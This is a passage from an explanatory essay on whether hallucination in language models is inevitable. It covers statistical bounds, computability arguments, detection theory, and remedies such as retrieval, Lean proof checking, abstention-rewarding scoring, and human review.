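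The statistical argument for hallucination also does not apply to facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala argue that a published article usually appears in several places, such as its author's website and various indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. The same is probably true of well-known court decisions. If so, the precedents that ChatGPT made up for a New York lawyer need another explanation, such as the limited capacity of a model that has to store many other things.

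The bound's implications for science are less clear. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions a model has practically no chance of making a discovery, because it can't tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. They therefore introduce a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If the model picks a true statement from the frontier with probability *γ*, it produces *γ*/(1 − *γ*) discoveries for each falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood when *γ* is 50%, and one per nine falsehoods when *γ* is 10%.

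Uzunoglu and colleagues conclude that models that discover must also hallucinate, but their definition of hallucination includes false conjectures, which are not hallucinations in the ordinary sense. A model can present its suggestions as conjectures, and a scientist can test them before anyone treats them as true.

### Experiments with once-seen facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models hallucinate more when more of their training examples state facts that appear only once. They started with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. Miao and Kearns varied how often statements were repeated and trained each model on 10,000 statements.

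As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have had to hallucinate at a rate of nearly 100%. The result doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But the share of once-seen facts alone would have predicted the actual rate poorly. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably between models and data sets, so they treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect.

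They then trained four transformers (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies with a name, a birth date, a hometown and four other attributes. The share of biographies seen only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when that share was low.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In the GPT-2 models, repetition near the end made hallucination worse, but repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%. Repetition may also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

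These experiments support the predicted link, but all four transformers have fewer than a billion parameters and are far weaker than current chatbots. The journal lists two reviewers by initials and employer, and these match Kalai and Vempala, so the review was probably not independent of the theory.

Das and Srivastava's experiment is weaker evidence. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked a human and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share they rejected closely followed the innovation rate. But the test measured plausibility more than truth, because a text can look like a review and still make false claims about a restaurant.

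Uzunoglu and colleagues studied whether training on facts seen only once can have benefits. They trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of their training examples appeared only once, and the diversity of the data didn't explain the difference. Repeating examples to reduce hallucination might therefore also make a model less likely to propose something new and true.

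## Whether a system can detect its hallucinations or abstain instead

Most of the impossibility proofs weaken once a system may say "I don't know". A program that contradicts every prediction about itself can't make a model wrong if the model declines to predict, and the lower bound on hallucinations about birthdays falls below zero if the model abstains on people it doesn't know. Abstention is probably the best general reply to the claim that hallucination is inevitable, but a system can avoid every error by answering nothing. The useful question is therefore how much a system can answer without ever being wrong. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Takuma Imamura sets two requirements. A system is sound if none of its definite answers is false, and it covers a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to all of them.

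### Programs that print 0 or 1

Halting questions are a harsh test of coverage, because nobody can confirm that a program runs forever just by watching it. A fairer test uses questions that anybody could settle by waiting. For each program that needs no input and ends by printing 0 or 1, we ask which digit it prints. The system must always reply "0", "1" or "I don't know". It can't tell in advance which programs will stop, so we also ask it about programs that never do, and accept any reply for those.

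A system that is never wrong about the programs that print a digit must still abstain on infinitely many of them:

1. Suppose it abstains on only finitely many, say forty. A table can supply the forty missing digits, and "0" can replace "I don't know" everywhere else. This gives a program *R* that always replies and is right about every program that prints 0 or 1.
2. Write a program *D* that asks *R* which digit *D* prints, and then prints the other one.
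3. *R* always replies, so *D* prints 0 or 1 and stops. *R*'s reply about *D* is wrong, which contradicts step 1.

Logicians call the two sets of programs computably inseparable, because no program that always stops can sort every member of one set from every member of the other. Scott Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, calls *R*'s task the Consistent Guessing Problem and credits a similar argument to a 1967 textbook by Stephen Kleene. The task is impossible, but Jessica Taylor's *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* (2024) proves that it is strictly easier than deciding whether programs halt.

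The infinitely many abstentions can be rare, just as infinitely many errors can. Suppose the system runs each program for a fixed number of steps and abstains if the program hasn't printed a digit by then. It never gives a false answer, and for any fixed distribution of questions, a high enough step limit brings its abstention rate on programs that do print a digit as close to zero as desired. But there is no general method for calculating how high the limit must be.

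Imamura extends the result to systems more powerful than any computer. A system that could consult an infallible source about which programs halt could answer every question above. But if the programs it is asked about can consult the same source, those that print 0 and those that print 1 form a new pair that the system can't separate. The same thing happens at every further level.

Imamura also considers systems that may run forever instead of replying. At the first level this helps, because the system can run the program and repeat the digit it prints. The system is then never wrong and covers every program that prints 0 or 1, although a user who asks about any other program may wait forever. At the second level this option no longer helps an ordinary program. If such a program did cover the harder pair, a system could use the infallible source to identify the questions that would get no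 reply and abstain on those instead. The theorem rules out such a system.

Mathematics gives a more natural example. For any consistent system of axioms to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies, no program that always replies can say "yes" to every sentence the axioms prove and "no" to every sentence they refute, even if it may abstain on the rest. Yet a long enough search would find the proof or disproof of any sentence that has one. For a weaker theory, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can decide every sentence, so full coverage without error is possible in principle. Imamura adds that this doesn't tell us whether a deployed language model will achieve it, and claims neither a new theorem of computability nor an estimate of real hallucination rates.

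### One problem in many wordings

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, find a similar obstacle in problems that look like school exercises. According to their Consistent Reasoning Paradox, there are collections of problems for which a system can always be right if each problem comes in one fixed wording, but a system that always answers and accepts every equivalent wording of the same problems must hallucinate infinitely often.

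In one example, a patient needs a total of one unit of a drug in the shortest possible time. Two treatments deliver *a*₁ and *a*₂ units per second. The solution is to use only the faster treatment. If *a*₁ is 1/10 and *a*₂ is 1/2, she needs two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If the rates are equal, any division of the time between the two is correct.

The wordings differ in how they describe the numbers. "0.5" and "1 divided by 2" cause no difficulty. But Bastounis and colleagues, following Turing, also let a program describe a number by printing ever closer approximations to it. Such a program might print 0.5 a billion times before its output shows that the number is slightly larger.

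A simplified version of the argument shows how this defeats a system that always answers. Both rates are described by programs that contain a copy of the system. Each program prints 0.5 while it runs the system on the question that the two programs form. If the system recommends mainly the first treatment, the programs make the second rate slightly higher than 0.5 and keep the first at exactly 0.5. Otherwise, they make the first rate slightly higher and keep the second at 0.5, so the system's answer is wrong in both cases.

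A system can avoid this trap if each problem has only one wording. The collections in the theorem contain only one problem with more than one solution, here the one with equal rates. The system can store that problem's wording with an answer. For every other problem, it calculates both rates more and more precisely until one is clearly larger. Given a different wording of the tied problem, it would run forever but never give a false answer. For some wordings of the tied problem, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove that the stored answer is right, so the system can be correct without being able to justify its answer.

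Bastounis and colleagues stress that these problems, like consistent guessing, are strictly easier than the halting problem. They also show how to write a trillion of the failure questions in MATLAB code, each using at most about 3,312 characters plus the system's own code, or just the part of it that handles basic arithmetic. In a language model that part may be most of the network, and then the question won't fit in the prompt. They reply that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, couldn't have a maximum input length. A person can scroll to the end of any string of zeros and report the last digit. But that takes reading only one digit, and nobody could work through billions of characters of code by hand.

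The term "consistent reasoning" also suggests something more ordinary than what the theorem covers. Bastounis and colleagues introduce it with "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?" If a program can translate every wording of a problem into one standard form, as it could with these two, a system that answers the standard form correctly can answer every wording correctly. The paradox requires descriptions of numbers that no program can reliably translate. People can't reliably translate them either, so I don't think failing on them shows much about whether a chatbot will contradict itself when a user rephrases a question.

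### When a correct "I don't know" is computable

A system can escape the paradox by abstaining when a time limit runs out. Bastounis and colleagues prove that there is a system that takes a question and a time limit and, within that limit, either gives a correct answer with a proof or says "I don't know". In the example, the system compares the two rates until time runs out and answers only if it has found that one is larger. It always answers if the rates differ and the limit is long enough, but if they are equal, it abstains however long the limit is.

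Bastounis and colleagues define the "I don't know" function of such a system as 1 for every question it will eventually answer and 0 for every question it never will. In the example, the function is 1 exactly when the rates differ. A program can confirm a 1 by running until the answer appears, but it can't confirm a 0 by waiting, however long it runs. Functions with this one-sided property belong to a class called Σ₁. A system can therefore abstain correctly with a time limit, but no system can determine in finite time, for every question, whether more time would help, so it will abstain on some questions it could have answered with a longer limit.

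A separate checker can't reliably detect the errors of a system that always answers, even if the checker is given a correct solution. Suppose the system recommends the second treatment and the correct solution recommends the first. The system is then right only if the two treatments' rates are exactly equal, so the checker has to determine whether they are, which the system didn't have to do in order to answer.

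Letting the checker toss coins doesn't help either. Suppose a randomized checker gives the right verdict with probability above 1/2 on every question in some set. A checker that uses no coins could then trace the possible sequences of tosses until those leading to one verdict have a combined probability above 1/2, and that verdict would always be right for questions in the set. The theorem rules out a checker that beats a coin toss on every question, but a checker could still be right about 99.9% of the questions people ask. Bastounis and colleagues' conclusion that an AGI can't be "almost sure" of its answers is therefore too strong as a claim about practice.

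The paradox holds for any program, however it was trained, but it gives no error rate. The statistical bounds of Kalai and colleagues give a rate, but only for models trained to match a distribution of text. Both results allow for a system that abstains. The paradox includes a method for building one, but only for particular mathematical problems, and the theorem does not show that ordinary training would lead a language model to that method.

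In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) distinguishes the formal function from the abstention that developers can build, where a model declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models reason consistently in the theorem's sense, but still treats the theorem as one of three reasons to make models abstain.

A confidence threshold gives up the guarantee of never being wrong. In return, developers can choose how much coverage to exchange for how much accuracy. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, a model is 99% sure of its answer to 600, 80% sure of its answer to 300, and 30% sure of its answer to the other 100. If these figures match how often it is right, the expected results are:

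| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 136 | 13.6% |
| 80% | 900 | 66 | 7.3% |
| 99% | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |

The first 100 abstentions prevent 70 errors. The next 300 prevent 60, at the cost of 240 correct answers.

### Learning to detect from true statements

Developers could also train a detector to find a model's errors without changing the model. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector can learn to tell if a model ever hallucinates. Rice's theorem already rules out a general test that reads a program's code. Their detector can find out whether the model is able to produce any given statement, so the difficulty is instead that it has to learn from examples which statements are true.

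Their analysis relies on language identification in the limit, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967. A "language" is a set of statements, which we can think of as everything true in one possible world. The learner has a list of possible languages. An opponent secretly picks one and reveals its statements one at a time, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. After each statement, the learner guesses the language. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, all its guesses are right, even if it doesn't know when it has reached that point.

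True statements can expose a guess that is too small, because sooner or later the opponent reveals a statement that the guess leaves out. They never expose a guess that is too large. Suppose there are infinitely many numbered statements. In World 0, all of them are true. In World 1 only statement 1 is false, in World 2 only statement 2 is false, and so on. The model under test can produce every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except World 0. The opponent can defeat any detector as follows:

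1. Reveal the other statements in order, but hold back statement 1. If the detector never reports a hallucination, continue forever. The world is then World 1, and the detector has failed.
2. If the detector does report a hallucination, reveal statement 1 and hold back the next statement that hasn't appeared yet. Wait for another report.
3. Go on in the same way.

If the detector reports hallucinations infinitely often, every statement eventually appears. The world is then World 0, where the model never hallucinates, so those reports are wrong. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes an opponent of this kind, which keeps switching between languages to confuse a learner.

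Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements is possible for exactly those lists of languages that a learner can identify in the limit. A learner that has identified the true language can go through all statements in turn and check whether the model can produce one outside that language. Conversely, a learner that has a detector can run it on each language on the list as if that language were a model. The learner rules out languages that omit a true statement it has seen, along with those the detector flags as containing false statements. Eventually, the first language on the list to pass both tests is the true one.

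Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which lists of languages a learner can identify. Each language needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that isn't contained in any strictly smaller language on the list. World 0 has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its statements is also true in a world where only some other statement is false. Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which the first language contains the positive multiples of 1, the second the multiples of 2, and so on. They say that no detector exists for this list, which seems to be a mistake, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. A learner can identify the language by guessing the greatest common divisor of the numbers revealed so far, and the number 3 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 3.

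Avoiding hallucination can be easier than detecting it. Karbasi and colleagues contrast their result with one by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who proved that for every list of infinite languages, a program can learn from true statements alone to produce new true statements, with no errors after some point. For the numbered statements, the program only has to pick a higher number each time. It makes at most one error, because at most one statement is false. The program never determines which world it is in, and it skips many true statements.

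### Labelled falsehoods and finite data

Detection becomes possible for every list of languages if the opponent goes through all statements, true and false, and labels each one correctly. The detector then reports a hallucination whenever the model can produce a statement labelled false so far. If the model never hallucinates, the detector is right from the start. If the model can produce a falsehood, that falsehood gets its label after finitely many steps, and the detector is right from then on. In the numbered example, a single "false" label is enough for the detector to decide correctly.

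Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. The support is rather weak, because the proof assumes that every statement eventually gets a correct label. The paper leaves open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs and whether it still works if some labels are wrong.

Neither theorem implies much about a detector with finite data. The negative result shows that in the worst case a detector never settles on the right verdict, but it could still make few mistakes on ordinary models. The positive result does not limit how long a detector may be wrong before it succeeds. Finite data can still support a weaker conclusion. If people check 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate on such prompts is below about 0.1%, because a model with a higher rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time.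 Karbasi and colleagues suggest that future work consider a similarly relaxed problem, in which a detector only has to determine whether the density of hallucinations is above some threshold.

Detectors can also use evidence that the theorems leave out. Karbasi and colleagues treat a model as a set of possible outputs, ignoring how often it produces each one. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, compares several answers from the same model, because invented answers tend to vary more than true ones. Sultan and colleagues got a large gain on C programs by recording "unknown" whenever a model's ten answers disagreed, which shows that comparing answers can work even for questions from an undecidable family. The method can't catch an error that the model makes all ten times, and it discards correct answers whenever one of the ten differs.

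## What follows for retrieval, tools, checking and scoring

Developers try to reduce hallucination by giving a model documents to read, letting it run programs, checking its output, training it to abstain, or making it larger. Each remedy makes an assumption behind some of the impossibility arguments false but leaves other arguments intact. A remedy that doesn't get around the diagonalization argument can still prevent many everyday errors, because diagonalization doesn't explain those errors.

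### Retrieval and the "oracle escape"

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the prompt and adds them to the model's input. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) calls this an "absolute" escape from hallucination and offers a proof.

They treat the document collection as an oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of some kind in a single step, even if no program could. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem, for instance, can decide whether any ordinary program halts. The theorem can be put as follows:

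*There is a ground truth on which every ordinary model hallucinates, but on which a model with a suitable oracle never does.*

The first half of the proof is a diagonal argument. For each model, there is a prompt about the model's answer to that same prompt. The oracle returns "The answer is not …", followed by the model's answer. In the second half, a model with access to the oracle forwards every prompt to it and copies the reply. The paper defines the ground truth as whatever the oracle returns, so the copy is always right.

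This has little bearing on document search, because the second half of the theorem assumes an oracle, a source that returns the truth for every prompt, much as the fact-checking proof of Banerjee and colleagues assumed an ideal model to copy. A real document collection is a finite file, and the search software is an ordinary program. Together with the model, they form one larger program, which must also hallucinate by the first half of the theorem. People can keep adding documents, so the whole system isn't quite a fixed program. But to turn the collection into the oracle, they would have to add the right answer to every diagonal question before anyone asked it.

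Retrieval works much better against the same paper's argument about capacity. A model has finitely many parameters, so it can't store unlimited amounts of text that follows no pattern. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for the third paragraph on page 78 of *1984*, word for word. A copy of the novel, which takes up less than a megabyte, is enough to answer this without an oracle.

The same is true of the arbitrary facts behind Kalai and Vempala's lower bound. If the software puts the right page of a birth register in the prompt, the model can copy a date that was not in its training data. The bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and that assumption no longer holds once the model has the page. The model can still err if the register omits the person, the search returns the wrong page, the page contains a mistake, or the model misreads it.

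Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with invented scientific facts, for example that an element called Aurorium is a room-temperature superconductor. They invented the facts so that none could have been in the model's training data. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, 1,000 questions. One version of the system searched the facts, another was trained further on them, and a third searched at first and was then trained on the facts that came up often.

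| | Accuracy | Score with 15% noise in the data | Accuracy lost on older questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 98.6% | 76.5% | 0% |
| Further training | 81.0% | not applicable | 12.4% |
| Both | 96.5% | 92.3% | 1.1% |

Even with clean data, retrieval failed on about 1.4% of questions, although the theorem implies it should never fail. If the noise made 15% of the facts false and the model only copied them, accuracy would have been about 84%, so the noise probably caused other errors too. The combined system handled the noise better because it relied less on the retrieved text once it had learned a fact. That helps when the documents are wrong, but it would do harm if the documents were right and the model's memory was out of date.

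Errors were far more common in earlier tests of commercial products. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University reported that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of test queries, even though the tools search real legal documents. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited didn't support it. An answer that described a real case wrongly therefore counted, which is a different problem from the invented precedents in the New York brief.

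These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the products and their models have changed. Kalai and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's September 2025 announcement of their paper that some models get nearly 100% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Those models probably had web search, because four leading models of that year got only 37% to 71% right in a later test at default settings. If so, retrieval can remove most errors on questions that have a short answer somewhere on the web, but a lawyer's question often has no such answer.

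### Running programs and checking proofs

A tool that runs programs gives a model exact arithmetic and more computing time. It removes simple errors, such as miscounted letters, and the limit on computation in a single pass that Sikka and Sikka relied on.

A tool that runs programs doesn't remove the diagonal argument. The program *P* described earlier runs a model on a question about *P*'s own output and then prints something else. A model with the tool could run *P* to find the answer. But if *P* calls the model together with its tool, the model runs *P*, which calls the model again, and so on without end. The system has to stop the loop at some point, and then it can either guess or abstain.

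A program can easily check a proof that somebody has written out in full. The proof is a finite list of lines, and the program confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. The check always finishes, and its result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. Undecidability applies to a different task, which is deciding whether a statement has a proof at all. For any consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic, no program can do this for every statement.

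A developer can therefore use an unreliable model to generate proofs, release only those that pass the check, and print "I don't know" otherwise. If the axioms are true and the checker works, this system never outputs a false theorem. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker only has to check individual proofs, not the model itself. LeCun's formula also matters much less here. A single wrong step still invalidates a proof, but the checker rejects that proof and the model can try again, which takes more computing time. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%.

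The limit on coverage that Imamura describes remains, so the system must still abstain on infinitely many sentences that the axioms prove or refute.

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues propose having language models write their proofs in Lean, because the models' unreliability limits their use in mathematical research. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results in August 2026, each with a Lean certificate.

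A much larger release followed on October 6. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given an internal model roughly 4,000 problems and that the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

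An error found within a day led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derived papers used (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Lean would reject a proof with such a mistake if the formal version followed the written one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

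Nobody can calculate an error rate from these reports. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only what OpenAI had withdrawn after one day, and the 372 families correspond to only about 9% of the problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the model abstained on the rest or wrote false proofs that OpenAI discarded.

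Asking another language model is no substitute for a formal check. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that its author, a mathematician, asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". ChatGPT could have hallucinated that verdict, whereas anyone can check a Lean proof by rerunning it.

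A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. A month before the large release, OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. A reader would still have been wrong to conclude from the Lean proof that a computer had checked the paper's argument.

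Few claims outside mathematics and software have a formal proof. No axioms imply that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so a checker can only compare the claim with a record that people trust. Software can confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist and that the quotations match, but it can't prove that a case supports the lawyer's argument. A program can check a drug dose against a table, but someone has to decide whether the table is right for the patient.

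### Scores that reward abstention

Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucination after post-training partly to how developers grade models. On a test that counts only correct answers, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

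Their proposal is to state the cost of an error in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that the test announces. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by 1 − *t* shows that this is positive exactly when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering therefore improves the expected score only if the model is more than *t* confident. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) An answer with 80% confidence then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one with 70% confidence has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

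The imaginary model from the previous section shows why the test instructions have to state the penalty. Its confidence in its answers was 99% on 600 questions, 80% on 300 and 30% on 100. The table gives its expected score under three penalties.

| The model answers if its confidence is at least | No penalty | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always) | **864** | 456 | −360 |
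| 80% | 834 | **636** | 240 |
| 99% | 594 | 576 | **540** |

The best rule for when to answer depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model can't apply the right rule unless the penalty is specified in advance. Some exams deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to, and students are told this beforehand.

Training that rewards abstention would undermine the calibration assumption behind the lower bounds of Kalai and colleagues. The announcement says hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain", but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions cannot be answered. These claims are compatible, since a model can decline to answer such questions.

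The announcement compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA to show the effect of abstention. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, tests four more models on the same 4,326 questions. It also tries a simple check in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. For these four models, the percentages of wrong and missing answers below are derived from the published scores by subtraction, so they may be off by a point.

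| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 61% | 9% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-5 with check | 42% | 14% | 44% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Grok 4 with check | 36% | 15% | 49% | 29% |
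| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 34% | 20% | 46% | 37% |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini is also unreliable, since more than half of the answers it does give are wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would score −4 per 100 questions, while a program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0.

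The consistency check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and one third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also cost each model between 3 and 13 correct answers per 100 questions, so a ranking by accuracy would discourage developers from using it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

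But stating the rule didn't make the models good at judging their own answers. Without a check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain every time. The experiment used default settings and no special training, and all four models date from 2025. It shows that the new scoring would reward a useful check, but it doesn't show how well developers could train a model to estimate its confidence for such tests.

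The *Nature* paper concedes that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts. A model also has to learn when a cautious phrase such as "I would guess" is better than abstaining, and the scoring rule doesn't account for such phrases. Xing's headline predicted that OpenAI's solution would kill ChatGPT, and a chatbot that declined 30% to 49% of all requests would lose users. But everyday requests are probably easier than SimpleQA questions such as which years Santa Anna was vice president, so the same check should lead to fewer abstentions in everyday use.

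### More data and larger models

For facts that appear many times in the training data, the lower bound of Kalai and colleagues is zero or close to it, and models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. Book and article references are an exception, because models have often invented them. The *Nature* paper suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. If so, a better model would help, but a database search would help more. Frequently repeated claims can also be false. If many web pages repeat a misconception, a base model can learn it, and more copies would make that more likely.

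A fact that appears once in the training data is harder to retain, but a model with enough capacity can memorize it. Wang and colleagues agree that larger models ease this problem. Accuracy on SimpleQA ranges from 22% to 71%, which is consistent with some models having stored many more rare facts than others, though the models also differ in other ways.

Making a model larger does not help it produce a fact that is absent from its data and follows no rule. The announcement compares this to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays. The software will do no better than chance on the dates, however well it recognizes cats and dogs. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling errors disappear as models grow.

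A model that has stored fewer facts does not necessarily hallucinate more. GPT-5-thinking-mini gave 26 wrong answers per 100 questions and Gemini 3 Pro gave 28, though Gemini gave more than three times as many correct answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can abstain, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

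Developers can add facts to a finished model through further training, but this is less dependable than giving it the documents. In the experiment with invented facts, further training alone gave 81% accuracy and damaged older knowledge. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it. Training can be cheaper in the long run because retrieval adds a cost to every query. In Wang and colleagues' test, the combined system became cheaper than pure retrieval after about 287 queries.

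More parameters don't help against diagonalization. In the words of Wang and colleagues, "A larger Turing Machine is still a Turing Machine."

### Arguments and remedies compared

In the table, "no effect" means that the argument applies to the improved system just as it did to the original model.

| Argument | Retrieval | Programs and formal checks | Abstention | More data or a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
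| Rice's theorem | No effect | A checker can judge single outputs, so nobody has to judge the model | No effect | No effect |
| Diagonalization | No effect | No effect, though a checked answer is still right | Prevents false answers but leaves some questions open | No effect |
| Limited computing time | Helps if someone has stored the answer | Adds computing time | Prevents false answers | Raises the limit |
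| Sparse examples | Helps if a document covers the case | Helps if someone can program the rule | Replaces guesses | Helps most if the answers follow simple rules |
| Compounding errors | Can lower the risk per statement | Catches errors in the steps it checks | Lets the model stop before a doubtful step | Can lower the risk per step |
| Facts missing from the data | Removes the problem for facts in the documents | Helps only if the program can look up the fact | Prevents false answers | Helps only if the new data contain the fact |

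### When people have to check

Wang and colleagues propose that, in high-stakes uses, operators should give a system only tasks whose complexity lies within its "computational class", and the system should abstain on anything harder. This rule is difficult to apply to single questions, because complexity classes describe infinite families of questions, and the same question about a loop can belong to both an undecidable family and a very easy one. A measured error rate on similar questions is a better guide to what a system can do safely.

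In many uses that rate will stay above zero, so the operator has to decide whether a person should check the answers. Suppose 1% of answers contain an error, a reviewer catches 90% of these, and each review costs $20. Reviewing every answer is worthwhile if an undetected error costs more than 20/(0.01 × 0.9), or about $2,200. If an error costs $5,000, the amount of the fine in the New York case, each review saves $45 on average, which is $25 more than it costs. The same review would not be worth $20 for a chatbot that recommends films.

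OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After experts had commented, OpenAI considered at least five of the ten attempts likely to be correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had also been confident about another attempt that turned out to be wrong.

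Experts are scarce, and models can write faster than people can read. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a formal verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That would have let mathematicians start with results whose logic a computer had checked, and spend their time checking whether the formal statements match the papers' claims.

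Other checks need no expertise. The New York lawyer could have searched a legal database for the cases ChatGPT cited and found that they didn't exist.
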